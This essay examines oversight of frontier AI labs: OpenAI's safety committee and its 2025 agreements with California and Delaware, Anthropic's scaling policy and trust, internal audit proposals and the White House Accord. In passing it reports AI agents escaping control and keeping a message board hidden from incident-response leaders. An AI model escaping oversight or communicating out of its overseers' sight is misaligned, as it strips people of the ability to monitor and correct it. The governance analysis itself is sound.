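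In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for undertakings about how the nonprofit foundation would control the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these terms:

- The committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract with the company must give it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
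- It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings, and must receive any safety information that the company's board receives.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

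The foundation must also notify California before any material change to the committee's authority. Delaware obtained very similar commitments. The state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The rule about the mission is less strict than it looks, because a director could sincerely believe that a quick release serves OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The power to halt a release is more useful because the committee can use it without proving that anyone acted for money.

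Neither OpenAI nor the state can end the California agreement alone, and either can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The state's November 2026 lawsuit is in that court and names the foundation, but neither of the two claims IBTimes UK describes is for breach of the 2025 undertakings, so the court may never have to decide whether the committee did its job.

### Whether the committee can add a risk

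The committee can stop a release that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows, so it isn't limited to the framework's three tracked categories. For example, it could refuse to approve the next model until OpenAI had tested how well the model manipulates people.

Adding a risk permanently is harder. OpenAI has two frameworks for severe risks, and neither gives the committee a formal right to propose a change:

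| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who can propose a change | Not specified | The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five named officers |
| Who handles or decides it | Leadership decides, after the advisory group makes a recommendation | The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary |
| The committee's role | It can review decisions and demand reports; the full board can reverse a decision | It receives material updates "for oversight" |

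The full board can also order a different course of action under the Preparedness Framework, so determined directors could probably insist on a new risk category. But they would have to think of the risk themselves or hear about it from someone else. A committee that receives updates only after managers have written them will notice a bad threshold more easily than a missing risk. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also receive updates so that they can oversee systemic risk for European purposes.

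It's also unclear what counts as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose writers include Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, points out in a September report on the restructuring that OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract containing the approval right or the 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority. A narrow reading might cover cyberattacks but exclude emotional dependence on a chatbot. The memorandum does require OpenAI to keep reducing risks to "teens and others", which suggests that California had a broader idea of safety, but that clause doesn't mention the committee.

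The memorandum is also unclear about the committee's power over research. The committee oversees safety practices in both development and deployment, but the memorandum expressly mentions only its power to halt a release. The approval right might cover restarting tests of a model never meant for release, like the one behind the Hugging Face breach, but that depends on the unpublished contract.

### What reaches the committee

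The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony in Musk's case. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had held up models on many other occasions by asking for more information before a final review. He said nobody had pushed back. The committee is therefore more than a formality, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why, so they can't tell whether it has ever raised a risk that managers hadn't already identified.

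OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Its Preparedness Framework is firmer, making the group responsible for assessing every deployment the framework covers. The looser wording could simply reflect the many routine decisions about less capable models. But if managers choose which decisions to send up, the committee can use its approval right only on those decisions.

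The chair's right to information has a similar weakness. He automatically receives whatever safety information the company's board receives, so if managers don't tell that board about a problem, he doesn't hear about it either. The committee can demand more from OpenAI's leadership, but it has to know what to ask for. If OpenAI's incident-response leaders really didn't know about the agents' message board in early July, even a complete and honest briefing from them would have left it out.

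The campaign Not For Private Gain says there is no public record of whether the committee learned about the agents' earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. The campaign also argues that a committee of part-time directors needs its own staff, and it found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

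The foundation could help with this, because the California agreement requires the company to give it free staff, research and technology. If the two disagree about how much the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. Borrowed employees would know where to find the records, but they would depend on the company for their next job. For the most sensitive questions, the committee would do better to hire a few people itself.

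Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for appointing a second director who sits only on the foundation's board. The site calls this the bare minimum. Two is the fewest such directors the agreement allowed, but it didn't require the new one to know anything about AI safety, so OpenAI did more than it had to by choosing Christiano.

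The committee had clear authority to question OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it designated Astra Critical without publishing an update. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when they should have come from an existing standard. The safeguards may have been good, but the directors had no published standard to judge them by.

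### Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives its directors a more direct role in changing the rules. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's managers therefore couldn't drop a risk category on their own authority, whereas OpenAI's leadership can. But the same procedure applied to version 3.0, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, so board approval doesn't prevent changes that directors support.

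The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. It can use this power to replace directors who neglect safety, but it doesn't approve models or write the list of risks. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

Version 2.2 also required the chief executive and the scaling officer to send the board and the Trust their decision to deploy a model, the report on its capabilities, and any feedback from inside or outside the company before they went ahead. The feedback is especially useful to directors because it can include objections that managers have rejected.

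Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic began to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, with some redactions. In certain circumstances it must also appoint outside experts, who review the full or nearly full report and publish their assessment of its reasoning. These reviewers could point out that the report omits a danger, which isn't part of the job of any of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and they start from a document Anthropic wrote.

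### An internal audit team that reports to the board

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has proposed a way for directors to get information that doesn't come through management. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), he argues that AI companies should set up internal audit teams, which are common in other large companies. Internal auditors are employees, but they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

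Schuett draws on a standard model that divides risk management into three "lines". At an AI company, the first line would be the researchers and product teams who build models, and they would manage the risks in their own work. The second would be safety and risk specialists, who would advise and challenge those teams. The third would be the internal auditors, who would tell the board whether the other two lines were doing their jobs.

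An audit team at OpenAI in 2022 could have compared the safety panel's approvals with a list of the models in use and told the directors about the India test. Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could be a contact for whistleblowers. The employee who knew about the test could then have reported it to the auditors instead of raising it in the corridor outside a board meeting.

He acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. Lack of expertise is probably the hardest of these problems. Someone trained in financial auditing could confirm that OpenAI ran its four biology tests, but might not notice that the tests rest on a doubtful assumption about what stops a novice from making a weapon. Few people could spot this, and most of them already work on safety at an AI company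 or for one of its outside evaluators, so hiring them as auditors would take them away from that work.

The board can partly protect the auditors' independence by appointing the chief auditor itself and setting the team's pay and budget. Paying auditors in company shares would weaken that protection, since a delayed launch could cost them money. The board would also have to tell the auditors explicitly to look for risks that the company's framework leaves out. Auditors who only check compliance with the framework would have passed a review of GPT-4o that contained no test for sycophancy, because the framework didn't require one.

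### The board committee in the White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for a board committee. This should change little at OpenAI, which already has a committee with powers that California can ask a court to enforce. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company for giving its committee no staff, no right to see internal records and no power to stop a launch.

The promise could make more difference at Meta, which also signed. If a committee had received the safety staff's written objections in 2024, it could have asked Mark Zuckerberg to justify his reported rejection of parental controls before the chatbots reached teenagers. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace its directors, so a committee would find it hard to overrule him even if it had the formal power.

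The accord's external auditor could strengthen these committees by reporting to them directly instead of to management. But OpenAI's description in ITPro of its commitment suggests that the auditor would examine only existing safeguards. If so, directors might still not hear about a risk that those safeguards don't cover.
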